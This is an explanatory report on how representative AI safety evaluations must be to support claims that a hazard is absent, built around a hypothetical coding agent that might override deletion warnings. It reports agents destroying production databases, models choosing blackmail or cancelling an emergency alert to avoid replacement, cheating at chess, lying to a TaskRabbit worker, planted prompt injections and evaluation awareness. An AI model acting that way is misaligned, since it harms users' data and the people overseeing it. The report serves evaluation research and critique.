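# How representative must a safety evaluation be to show that a hazard is absent?

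## What does a safety evaluation claim, and what makes it representative?

A safety evaluation tests an AI system for hazards, which are abilities or behaviours that could cause serious harm in use, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or a habit of deleting other people's data. Developers, governments or independent researchers set the system artificial tasks, record what it does and score the record. The developer then uses the score in deciding whether to release the system, and with what precautions.

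A safety evaluation nearly always tests a stand-in for the danger. In an explainer for policymakers, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evaluations of biological risk involve no actual attack, so they can measure only intermediate things, such as whether a model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning in a hypothetical scenario. Someone then has to argue from the test result to the risk in the real world. That argument can be short when the hazard appears in the test, but it must be longer for a clean result, in which the hazard does not appear, because the test may have missed a hazard that the system has.

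### A coding agent and 520 clean tasks

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and work through a software job with little supervision. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that do more than their users authorized, cites two real incidents: an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor erased PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026.

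In particular, the developer fears that the agent will see an explicit warning that the next step will destroy data, and take that step anyway because it is the quickest way to finish. To test for this, the developer writes 520 tasks, the same number as in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses that number for worked calculations. Each task is an ordinary job, such as upgrading a library or freeing disk space. During the task, a tool warns that the next command will permanently delete or overwrite something, and the agent can either go ahead or take a slower, safe route. The agent attempts each task once, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with one fixed set of tools. The developer checks the logs and finds that the warning appeared in all 520 runs and that the agent never overrode it.

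The developer wants to tell its customers that, in use, the agent will not override an explicit warning to take a destructive action. This claim covers customers' repositories and instructions and an unknown number of future jobs, none of which were in the sandbox. It does not cover data that the agent might destroy when no warning is on the screen, and the 520 tasks provide no evidence about that either.

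### From a task to a release decision

The example contains the usual parts of an evaluation. The agent carries out a task in an environment of files, services and tools. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out an ability or behaviour. For agents, it includes the prompts, tools and feedback loops that surround the model, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold. Scoring turns the record of a run into a verdict, and a threshold fixes the score at which the developer will act differently.

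As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a grader that records only whether the task succeeded gives the same score to a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's history. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tasks for coding agents, therefore gives each task a prohibited effect, such as deleting protected data, and a separate check that the agent completed the job. It also pairs each task with a harmless one that tests whether the agent can handle the workflow. Without that pairing, an agent that lacked the skill to reach the dangerous step would be mistaken for one that chose not to take it.

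According to Kaur, a measured harm rate depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to cause harm, and how) and the way the testers sampled. A change in any of the last four alters the rate even if the model stays the same.

The number then feeds into a decision. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that much later practice resembles, in which evaluation results feed a risk assessment, which informs or binds decisions about training, deployment and security. A worrying result may stop a release or change its terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and describes their commitments as "if-then" rules. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with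 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and monitoring. In the European Union, developers who sign the Code of Practice must submit a safety and security report on a model before releasing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Under an if-then rule, a model that scores below the threshold is released without the extra safeguards, so the rule implicitly treats a low score as a claim that the model lacks the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers declined to make that claim in 2025. The developers could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the extra safeguards as a precaution.

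### Capability and propensity

Weapons knowledge is a capability hazard, while overridden warnings are a propensity hazard. A capability is what a system can do when someone helps or pushes it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar philosophical definition, in which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a system tends to do in a given kind of situation. Shevlane and colleagues built their scheme on this distinction, separating "dangerous capability evaluations" from "alignment evaluations", which test for a propensity to use capabilities harmfully.

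A system can reliably recognise a harm and still often go ahead with the harmful action. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where completing a booking would harm someone, such as an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. It also asked the models separately what the record held about the person and whether anything should stop the booking. Models that reasoned before answering said to stop on 90–97% of the harmful tasks, against 9–15% of their harmless counterparts. Yet during the task itself, agents often confirmed the harmful booking. In 81–87% of one model's harmful runs, at its default reasoning effort, the agent had written down the conflict. A test of whether these systems could recognise the harm would have been reassuring, but largely irrelevant to whether they would complete the booking.

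The distinction also changes how testers should elicit behavior. To measure a capability, they push the system as hard as they can, because a weak attempt understates what it could do. To measure a propensity, they need to apply the same amount and kind of pressure as real use, because either more or less would distort the result. The coding agent is clearly capable of deleting a directory, but the developer's claim is about propensity, which always depends on the kind of situation.

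### Three kinds of claim

An evaluator may want to claim that a hazard can occur, that a quantity is close to a certain value, or that the hazard is absent. Each claim can be about a capability or a propensity. The figures in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | About a capability | About a propensity |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard can occur | With expert prompting, the agent broke into a guarded server | On an ordinary job, the agent overrode a warning and deleted data |
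| A quantity has about this value | The agent succeeds at about 30% of such break-ins | The agent overrides about 2 warnings in 100 |
| The hazard is absent | No attacker with a month and good tools could get the agent to break in | In customers' use, the agent overrides fewer than 1 warning in 10,000 |

One verified run shows that a hazard can occur, at least under that run's conditions. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about reading agents' logs for safety incidents, where a few confirmed cases may be all the evaluator needs. Estimating a quantity requires more runs, enough to make the estimate stable, and a stated population of situations to which it applies, since a 2% override rate on database migrations may not hold for website edits.

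In this report, an absence claim states that a hazard does not occur, or occurs below a stated rate, in a stated range of use. No finite number of tests can prove the strict form, that the hazard does not occur. Testers can hope to support the weaker form, which sets an upper limit on the hazard's rate, if they specify the behaviour, the rate and the range of use. The coding agent's developer has specified the behaviour but not the rate or the range of use. "In use" could mean the first month with fifty invited customers or every repository the agent ever works on.

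The result itself supports a narrower claim than either. The scoring program recorded no override on these 520 tasks, in this sandbox, with this version of the model and these tools. To extend that claim to customers' machines, the developer needs a linking assumption, a premise that connects behaviour in the test to behaviour in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that passing a test suite is evidence of compliance within the tested domain, but does not rule out different behaviour outside it.

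### Realism and representativeness

Two properties of a test are supposed to support the linking assumption, and people often confuse them. Realism is how closely a single test situation resembles a real one, including how it appears to the model. Representativeness is how closely the whole set of test situations matches the deployment distribution (the situations the system will encounter in real use, and how often) in the respects that affect the hazard. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a similar notion for automated driving. It compares the spread of conditions in a set of test scenarios with the spread on the road, which it treats as something engineers never know exactly.

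A little notation shows how the pieces fit. Let *w(s)* be the share of real use that falls in situation *s*, and *p(s)* the chance that the hazard occurs there. Then

rate in use = Σ *w(s)* × *p(s)*, summed over all situations.

A test has its own shares, *v(s)*, and its own chances, *q(s)*, because the same job may go differently in a sandbox. Its expected rate, Σ *v(s)* × *q(s)*, can differ from the rate in use because the shares differ or because the chances do. Suppose that 5% of the agent's real encounters with warnings come in jobs with muddled instructions, that it overrides 2% of the warnings there, and that it never does so elsewhere. The rate in use is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000. A suite with no muddled jobs would show no overrides, however many tasks it included. Its coverage, the share of the deployment distribution that the test situations represent, would be 95%, but the whole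 hazard would be in the other 5%.

Realism alone does not fix this. The developer could build a perfect replica of a bank's data centre, with years of plausible email, and have an operator press the agent to wipe a tape archive. If the product never connects to tape archives, that scene has a weight of zero in the sum. A cruder test might give the agent a folder of three dummy files, a job it cannot finish quickly without clearing the folder, and a one-line warning that clearing it is permanent. If the agent's choice depends only on the conflict between finishing fast and heeding a warning, this test contains the feature that matters and can represent thousands of real jobs. The claim that the choice depends only on that conflict is a linking assumption, and it needs evidence like any other.

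A test can fail to represent real use in four ways: the mix of situations; the tools, access and length of task; the effort of users or attackers; and what the model infers about the stakes. These four categories are this report's own. Kaur instead sets three conditions for any inference from a test to real use: the sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the particular items in the test.

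The difference between *v* and *w* is the mix of situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe that developers usually test on handwritten, synthetic or adversarial prompts, chosen because they are likely to bring out failures. They instead draw user messages uniformly from recent real conversations and have the new model answer those. A skewed sample can be acceptable. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes weighting each region of possible situations by how often it arises and how serious a failure there would be. An evaluator who knows the weights can correct for them afterwards, but reweighting can't correct for a region the sample leaves out. For the coding agent, vague instructions are an obvious candidate for a missing region. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested 2,208 versions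 of its prompts, varying how clearly the instruction stated its intent and its target while keeping the environment and the correct safe action fixed. It found that vagueness mostly led agents to guess.

*Overeager Coding Agents* identifies a subtler distortion of the mix. When the prompt stated the permitted scope, the agent could match its actions to the text instead of working out where the boundary lay. An explicit warning has some of the same effect. The developer's claim covers only explicit warnings, so this is a problem only if customers take the claim to mean that the agent can work out for itself what it should leave alone.

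The chance that a hazard appears in a given situation depends on the agent's tools, its access and the length of the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which measured how often coding agents violated the limits on their tasks, found that the same models behaved very differently under different agent frameworks, so a clean result with one set of tools may not hold with another. In *SEAM*, agents said to stop in 29–45% of the harmful tasks when the decisive fact was on the record in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier in an email. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, reports risks that rarely appear in simple settings. In one case, an agent succeeded in uploading a project but leaked a secret access key with it. If the 520 tasks each put the warning a few steps from the end of a short job, a day-long migration is a different situation even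 when the warning is worded the same way.

Users and attackers may also pressure or trick a model into unsafe behavior, and a test suite without such pressure or trickery represents only cooperative use. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which merely rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got around a model's safety training. The coding agent may face a customer who repeats "just get it done" for an hour, or a stranger who has planted a false note in a software library's documentation saying that the deletion warning is obsolete. *V³AST-Bench* builds tasks around both planted text of this sort and direct requests.

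Finally, a model's behavior may depend on what it judges to be at stake. An agent has good reason to think that a ten-row database called "test" holds nothing of value, so it may delete data there more freely than it would delete a customer's sales records. It may instead be more careful if it has noticed that someone is checking. The best-known case is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. But an agent can believe a task is real and still misjudge the value of the data.

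### Kinds of validity

Measurement researchers have an older vocabulary for these faults. As Kirgis and colleagues use the term, a test has internal validity if its score accurately reflects the property it is meant to measure in the system under test. The other definitions here follow *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). A test has construct validity if it measures the intended concept, in this case heeding warnings rather than, say, timidity about all commands. It has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, and external validity if its findings hold in other settings.

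Which kind of validity a flaw affects depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight limit on how much text an agent may process, which can cut the agent off halfway. This damages internal validity if the test is meant to show the agent's general ability at cyberattacks, but it is a problem of external validity if the test is meant to show how one particular configuration performs, limit included. The mix of situations mainly affects content validity, and the other three respects mostly affect external validity.

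Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim drawn from a test as well as on the test itself. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what was measured. By that standard, the 520 clean runs are good evidence for a modest claim about the sandbox. How well they support the developer's claim depends on how much of customers' work resembles them in the four respects above.

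## Is it enough that a test is useful for its stated purpose?

The developer might reply that nobody meant the 520 tasks to resemble customers' work. Scientists and engineers routinely rely on models that differ in most respects from what they represent, and they keep the ones that are useful. If the same standard applies to safety evaluations, the developer only has to show that the suite is useful for its purpose.

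### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science call this standard adequacy for purpose. On this view, a model is good if it serves a specified use, however little it resembles its target overall. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, contrasts this with the idea that a model's quality depends only on how accurately and completely it represents its target, which would make a perfect copy the ideal model. She is partly worried about overconfidence. When a simulation's output fits some observations, scientists tend to call the model "confirmed" and then trust its other results, even though they know some of its assumptions are false. She thinks it is safer to ask what evidence there is that the model will do one particular job. A developer who announces that its agent "passed safety testing" similarly encourages people to trust the agent more than they should.

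On Parker's main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use has a user, a method and circumstances. One of her examples is a computer model of storm surges, the rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. Its purpose is to predict whether the sea will pass set danger levels at particular places on the US coast within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, the method is their procedure for producing forecasts, and the circumstances include a climate like today's and computers that have power. She distinguishes this reliability from success on a single occasion, which may be weak evidence of success on the next.

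A model can represent its target well and still fail because of the user, the method or the circumstances. Its equations may be too complex for the user to find the explanation in them. A simplification may amplify errors that the forecasters' method usually introduces into the starting data. Leaving out something real can also help, as when a modeller removes a known process to see what it contributes.

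The coding agent's test suite fits this scheme. Its target is the agent's behaviour on customers' machines, and its user is whoever reads the score and approves the release. The method includes the fixed tools, the single attempt at each task and the scoring program. The circumstances include the version of the agent and the customers it will serve. *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) applies the same standard to data, so the standard covers the test results as well as the sandbox that produced them.

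The claim that a model is adequate for its purpose is itself a hypothesis, and Parker describes how to test it. In a direct test, evaluators examine a sample of real uses of the relevant type. How strongly the results support the hypothesis depends on the sample's size and on whether it is random or full of easy cases. Often a direct test is impossible or unwise. For example, modellers don't want to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a simulation correctly predicts where the radioactive material will go. They instead check the simulation against the spread of other materials in other places, and have to allow for the differences. If the terrain there was simple and the terrain around the reactor is complex, a correct prediction gives only weak support.

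Evaluators of rare hazards are in much the same position. To test the 520-task suite directly, the developer would need a record of many agents that passed it, including some that later destroyed customers' data.

### From a score to a claim

Educational testing arrived at a similar position. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that testers should validate the inferences they draw from a score and how they use it. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his theory to the metrics that researchers use to score computer-generated text. The idea goes back at least to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which Salaudeen and colleagues quote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some psychometricians disagree, but the view is widely held, and several professional bodies endorse it.

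Michael Kane, another psychometrician, turned the idea into a procedure called argument-based validation. Testers write out every step from the recorded performance to the decision, then look for evidence for each step, concentrating on the weakest. The coding agent's developer reasons from the logs to the verdict that no override occurred, then from these 520 tasks to similar tasks in the same sandbox, then from the sandbox to customers' machines, and finally from the agent's behaviour there to the decision to release. The logs support the verdict well, but the developer has so far gathered no evidence about whether the sandbox results would hold on customers' machines.

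Salaudeen and colleagues adapt this tradition to AI in a claim-centred framework. The evaluator starts from the claim and asks whether it concerns something directly observable (a "criterion") or an abstract quality (a "construct"). If the test measures what the claim is about, the evaluator mainly has to show content and external validity. If the test measures a different observable thing, the evaluator also has to show that this thing predicts what the claim is about. A claim about a construct needs the most support, including evidence that the test agrees with other measures of the same quality and does not just track something else, such as memory.

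Their worked example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Someone who used a high score to claim that a system would do well in general scientific question-answering would have to show that the two correlate. The coding agent's developer has picked the easiest kind of claim, because overriding a warning is observable and the suite measures it directly. "The agent respects users' data" would be harder to support. But even the easy claim depends on coverage and on transfer to other settings, and the sandbox runs establish neither.

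Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried the framework on 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the authors independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study received a high rating for external validity. The authors concede that the ratings involve a good deal of judgment, and add that a high rating may not be achievable for the most dangerous properties because responsible research practice sets limits.

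Parker's standard and Kane's lead to different conclusions when a test predicts well for reasons nobody understands. Salaudeen and colleagues, following the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, are willing to use such a test. If Mathematical Olympiad scores reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, people may use them for that purpose, even if no one agrees on what the Olympiad measures. A good track record can replace an argument, but tests for rare hazards hardly ever have such a record, so the evaluator has to argue for each step.

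### How sure is sure enough?

Parker remarks in a footnote that how likely success has to be can depend on how important the purpose is. Rudner (1953) had built an argument on this point in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

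One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This doesn't seem to meet the objection, since an evaluator could still report the strength of the evidence and leave the decision about release to someone else. The philosopher Heather Douglas later gave a better answer by pointing to choices scientists make earlier in a study, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample. The coding agent's developer faces similar choices. Suppose that in one run the agent heeds the warning but moves the files to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight. Scoring this run as clean lowers the chance of a false alarm but raises the chance of false certification, which means declaring a hazard absent when it is present.

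Douglas also limited the role of costs, which can affect how much evidence people demand but are not themselves evidence. An expensive delay may be a reason to accept weaker proof that the agent is safe, but not a reason to believe that it is safe. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect this debate with adequacy for purpose. They suggest that scientific assessment can accommodate practical and ethical values only if its purposes include practical and ethical goals.

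Simple decision theory turns this into a rule. Suppose that the agent is either dangerous or safe enough, that the developer can either release it or delay, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Let *P* be the probability, after testing, that the agent is dangerous. Then

expected cost of releasing = *P* × (cost of a wrong release)

expected cost of delaying = (1 − *P*) × (cost of a needless delay)

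Releasing is justified when its expected cost is no higher than that of delaying. Rearranging gives

*P* / (1 − *P*) ≤ 1/*L*, where *L* = (cost of a wrong release) / (cost of a needless delay).

The left-hand side is the posterior odds of danger, or the odds after the test. If a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100, a probability just under 1%.

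To get there from a test result, the developer multiplies its odds from before the test (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio. For a clean result, this ratio is the chance that a dangerous agent would produce it, divided by the chance that a safe agent would. If the developer starts with even odds, the ratio has to be 1/100 or lower. Kaur calculates a ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean trials when "dangerous" means a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" means half that rate. This lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 44%.

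The ratio falls only to 0.59 even if the alternative is an agent that never overrides a warning, so the test's weakness is not just due to those two rates being close together. At Kaur's figure of 0.77, the clean result could bring the odds down to 1 to 100 only if they were already about 1 to 77, so the developer would have to be nearly convinced before running the test.

The rule is a simplification. A real developer could also release to fifty customers first, or make the agent ask a person before it deletes anything. *L* also depends on whose losses count. A delay mostly hurts the developer, while data loss hurts its customers, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set *L* lower than its customers would.

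### One suite, three purposes

Suppose first that the developer runs the suite on every new version of the agent to decide whether to hold that version back and read its logs. A false alarm takes up an afternoon. For this purpose, the tasks must stay the same from version to version and must reveal damage to the agent's caution, but they don't have to mirror customers' work. If an update raised the override rate on these tasks to 1%, and the runs were independent, the suite would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one override. If the rate rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 41%. The suite is therefore a good alarm only for large regressions. The developer can check that the alarm works at all by running the suite on a positive control, here an older version known to override warnings.

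A customer choosing between two agents has a different purpose, which is to learn which one overrides warnings less often. If one agent overrides none of the 520 warnings and the other overrides 26, the suite has separated them clearly. This ranking can be right even if the percentages are wrong. For example, if both agents override twice as often in real use as in the sandbox, their order stays the same. Two agents with clean results tie, so the suite can rank agents only when they differ enough for at least one to fail.

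Rankings go wrong when a test distorts the results of different systems in different ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing how often attacks succeed against AI systems, points out that putting every system through the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for agents that operate phones, warns against giving systems credit for safety when they only do nothing at the risky moment. An agent that abandons every job when a warning appears would come top of the developer's ranking. Researchers have to measure case by case how well test rankings match those in real use, but the suite at least has a fair chance of serving this purpose.

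The test has no such chance of certifying that overrides are absent. For override rates around 1 in 1,000, the clean result is far too weak to satisfy the rule above, and the developer would need thousands more clean tasks. Kaur similarly finds that eight existing evaluation suites are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Adding more tasks does not help with situations that the suite leaves out. If no task has muddled instructions, the earlier agent that overrides warnings only when its instructions are muddled is certain to pass, and so is an agent that never overrides them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 whether the suite has 520 tasks or 520,000, and a pass does not change the odds that the agent is dangerous. A developer who uses the suite to catch regressions will miss some faults because of this omission, but a failure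 still shows that something is wrong. A certificate of absence is useful to customers only as assurance that there is no fault, and a suite with this omission cannot provide that assurance.

### Weak purposes and borrowed results

The adequacy-for-purpose view seems easy to abuse, because a developer can state a purpose so weakly that any test meets it. The developer could say that the suite exists "to inform the release decision", and even a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.77 informs that decision slightly. Parker mentions a very weak notion of adequacy, on which a model passes if somebody could use it in some way to reach the goal at least sometimes, but she sets this notion aside in favour of stronger ones. She also says that evaluators may have to spell out a purpose in much more detail before they know what would count as achieving it.

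Parker's account still lets people choose an easier purpose. Critics have complained that evaluators often cannot tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change within set margins of error. Parker replies that evaluators can instead ask whether the models are adequate for a less ambitious purpose, such as revealing what might happen. This is reasonable if the scientists then claim less. But a developer could similarly change a test's purpose from certifying that a hazard is absent to "looking for failures", and release the agent anyway.

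A second objection is that people quote results for purposes the test never had. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Harry Mayne writes that safety evaluations serve to show that a threat exists, estimate its severity, and steer money and researchers towards the worst threats. He worries that striking demonstrations of AI systems scheming against their overseers make the behaviour look more common than it is and draw resources away from other problems. People can also use reassuring results for the wrong purpose. If the developer mentions its regression score in a release note, a customer might read it as a certificate. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, warn that a metric should not "silently migrate" between purposes such as finding failures, detecting regressions and estimating how often failures occur.

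Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluating data when some people generate the data and others use them. Her example comes from microbiome research, but AI evaluation often has the same division of labour. The developer knows which situations it left out of the test suite, but the customer usually doesn't, and so cannot judge whether the suite is adequate for their own purpose.

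Both objections are much weaker if the evaluator has to state three things before testing: the decision the result will inform, the claim that decision requires, and the error the decision-maker will tolerate. The decision determines how bad each kind of error would be, and therefore *L*. The claim specifies a behaviour, a rate and a range of use, which determine what counts as "dangerous" in the likelihood ratio. "To inform the release decision" would not count as a purpose, because it includes neither a claim nor a tolerated error. A customer who reads the statement attached to a score can see that the developer produced the score for a different decision. The order matters because, after 520 clean runs, a developer could pick whatever rate the result supported.

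Salaudeen and colleagues advise stakeholders to decide the maximum risk they will accept before they weigh the evidence, and to demand more evidence where the potential harm is greater. Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a written record that links one decision to one product version and one limited claim, and names the person who accepted the remaining uncertainty. They have not systematically tested the record, and they admit that filling it in could become "compliance theater".

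Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to impose something similar. Developers would have to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if an evaluation revealed unacceptable danger, or if the justifications were missing or inadequate. One assumption they list is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the system could cause harm, and another is that their elicitation has brought out what the system can do. They also list the assumption that a system that fails a proxy task, a safer stand-in for a dangerous task, cannot do the dangerous task either. This is false if the dangerous task can be done without the skill the proxy requires.

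Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people, but they see no clear way to do so for AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes that no human would. They believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so their rule would stop a good deal of development if regulators applied it strictly to high-risk systems. This makes the proposal hard to adopt, though not inconsistent. It is also imprecise, because they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability" for high-risk systems but give no figure.

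The loss ratio can supply one. Suppose the coding agent's developer states its purpose in full. It will decide whether to release the agent to all customers or hold it back for a month, and the claim it is testing is that the agent will override fewer than 1 in 1,000 explicit warnings in customers' repositories over the next year. The developer sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds. When the purpose is this definite, it is enough for the suite to be useful, and the suite does not have to resemble real use for its own sake.

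However, this standard itself requires the test to be representative to some degree. Let *m* be the probability that, if the agent is dangerous in use, the danger lies wholly in situations that the suite leaves out or that play out differently in the sandbox. A dangerous agent is certain to pass in that case, so its overall chance of passing is at least *m*. Since a safe agent's chance of passing cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio is also at least *m*. The developer needs a ratio of 1/100 or lower, so *m* can be at most 1/100. The developer must therefore be at least 99% sure, before relying on the clean result, that an agent dangerous in customers' hands would have had some chance to show it in the test. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not increase that confidence.

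## What can an unrealistic test establish?

A developer that cannot reach that level of confidence can still learn something from an unrealistic test. One failure can show that a behaviour is possible, and a test can show that a model lacks a skill it would need to cause a harm. Evaluators can also draw a conclusion if a model passes a test they know is harder than reality, or fails one they know is easier. Each of these inferences depends on its own condition.

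### One failure shows that a behaviour is possible

If the coding agent had overridden a single warning in its 520 runs, the developer would have to give up the claim that the agent never does this, or explain why the conditions of that run could not arise in customers' work. It could not dismiss the failure just because the sandbox is crude. An existence claim states that a behaviour can occur under certain conditions, however common or rare those conditions are. To support such a claim, the evaluator only has to confirm that the behaviour occurred and describe the conditions accurately.

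Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" are a much-discussed example. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 worked inside a fictional company and could read its internal emails. It learned from them that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses, and left it only two real options: accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a harsher scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive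 die.

The researchers acknowledged that the setup was artificial. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived".

The percentages are therefore rates within one scenario, and nobody knows how often that scenario occurs in real use. If one in a million real deployments looked like the blackmail scenario, and Claude Opus 4 behaved there as it did in the test, the scenario would add about one case of blackmail per million deployments. The existence claim does not depend on how often the scenario occurs.

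The result is also specific to the models of 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models. The models mostly refused, and the paper interprets the unclear cases as refusals cut off by a length limit. It suggests that developers' training now produces refusals because the scenarios have been public for so long, and that a real test would need harder, less public ones. The refusals do not overturn the earlier finding, and they are weak evidence of how the newer models would behave in a situation that is not already well known.

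To show that a behaviour exists, a test must also elicit the behaviour itself. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In one example, a short text tells the model that its developer will retire it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive a jumble of chat messages, emails and files, with the news of its retirement somewhere in the middle and no mention of copying. To copy itself, it would have to use real tools. A model that answers "yes" to the short text has therefore shown only that it can give that answer.

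### Are contrived scenarios over-read?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers and their readers conclude too much from demonstrations like the blackmail experiment. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

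"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments without working out how often they would arise by chance. The programme collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

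Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming. One is that it relies on anecdotes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a famous story in which the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. Another fault is loose scoring. In a study of models that cheat at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, a clear enough case of cheating, but the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, which might simply be bad ones.

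Summerfield and colleagues also complain that studies often lack a control condition. A model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and researchers then report that it resists shutdown. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as telling the model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the original result may come from the contradictory instructions and have little to do with survival.

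They object to the blackmail study mainly because it was contrived. According to the study's own supplementary materials, the story closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They argue that the study therefore shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but reveals little about how inclined models are to do so or how often it would happen in the world.

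*contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the experiments. It accepts that the prompts were unlikely and that finding them may have taken hundreds of attempts. But it argues that the experiments are meant to map which situations lead to which actions, so they are useful if they show that a dangerous action is possible and which framing brings it out. It treats typical behaviour as a separate question. The post also suggests measuring how long people take to elicit the behaviour, to give some idea of how far ordinary use is from producing it.

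The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but object that a single incident might be a fluke. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have made a mistake, and only repetition would show whether the player cheats. This is a good reason not to infer a trait from one incident, but it does not count against the blackmail finding, because models blackmailed in at least 79% of runs. For some hazards, the distinction between a fluke and a trait also hardly matters, since losing a database harms a customer just as much if the agent had no settled tendency to delete it.

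The critique is much stronger against researchers' explanations of the behaviour they observe. If a model writes a blackmail message in a test, that proves the behaviour can occur, but it does not establish that the model wants to survive. The model may have been playing a part, or solving the puzzle in the only way the scenario allowed. Similar results from many companies' models do not settle this, because the same scenario may have led them all to the same behaviour.

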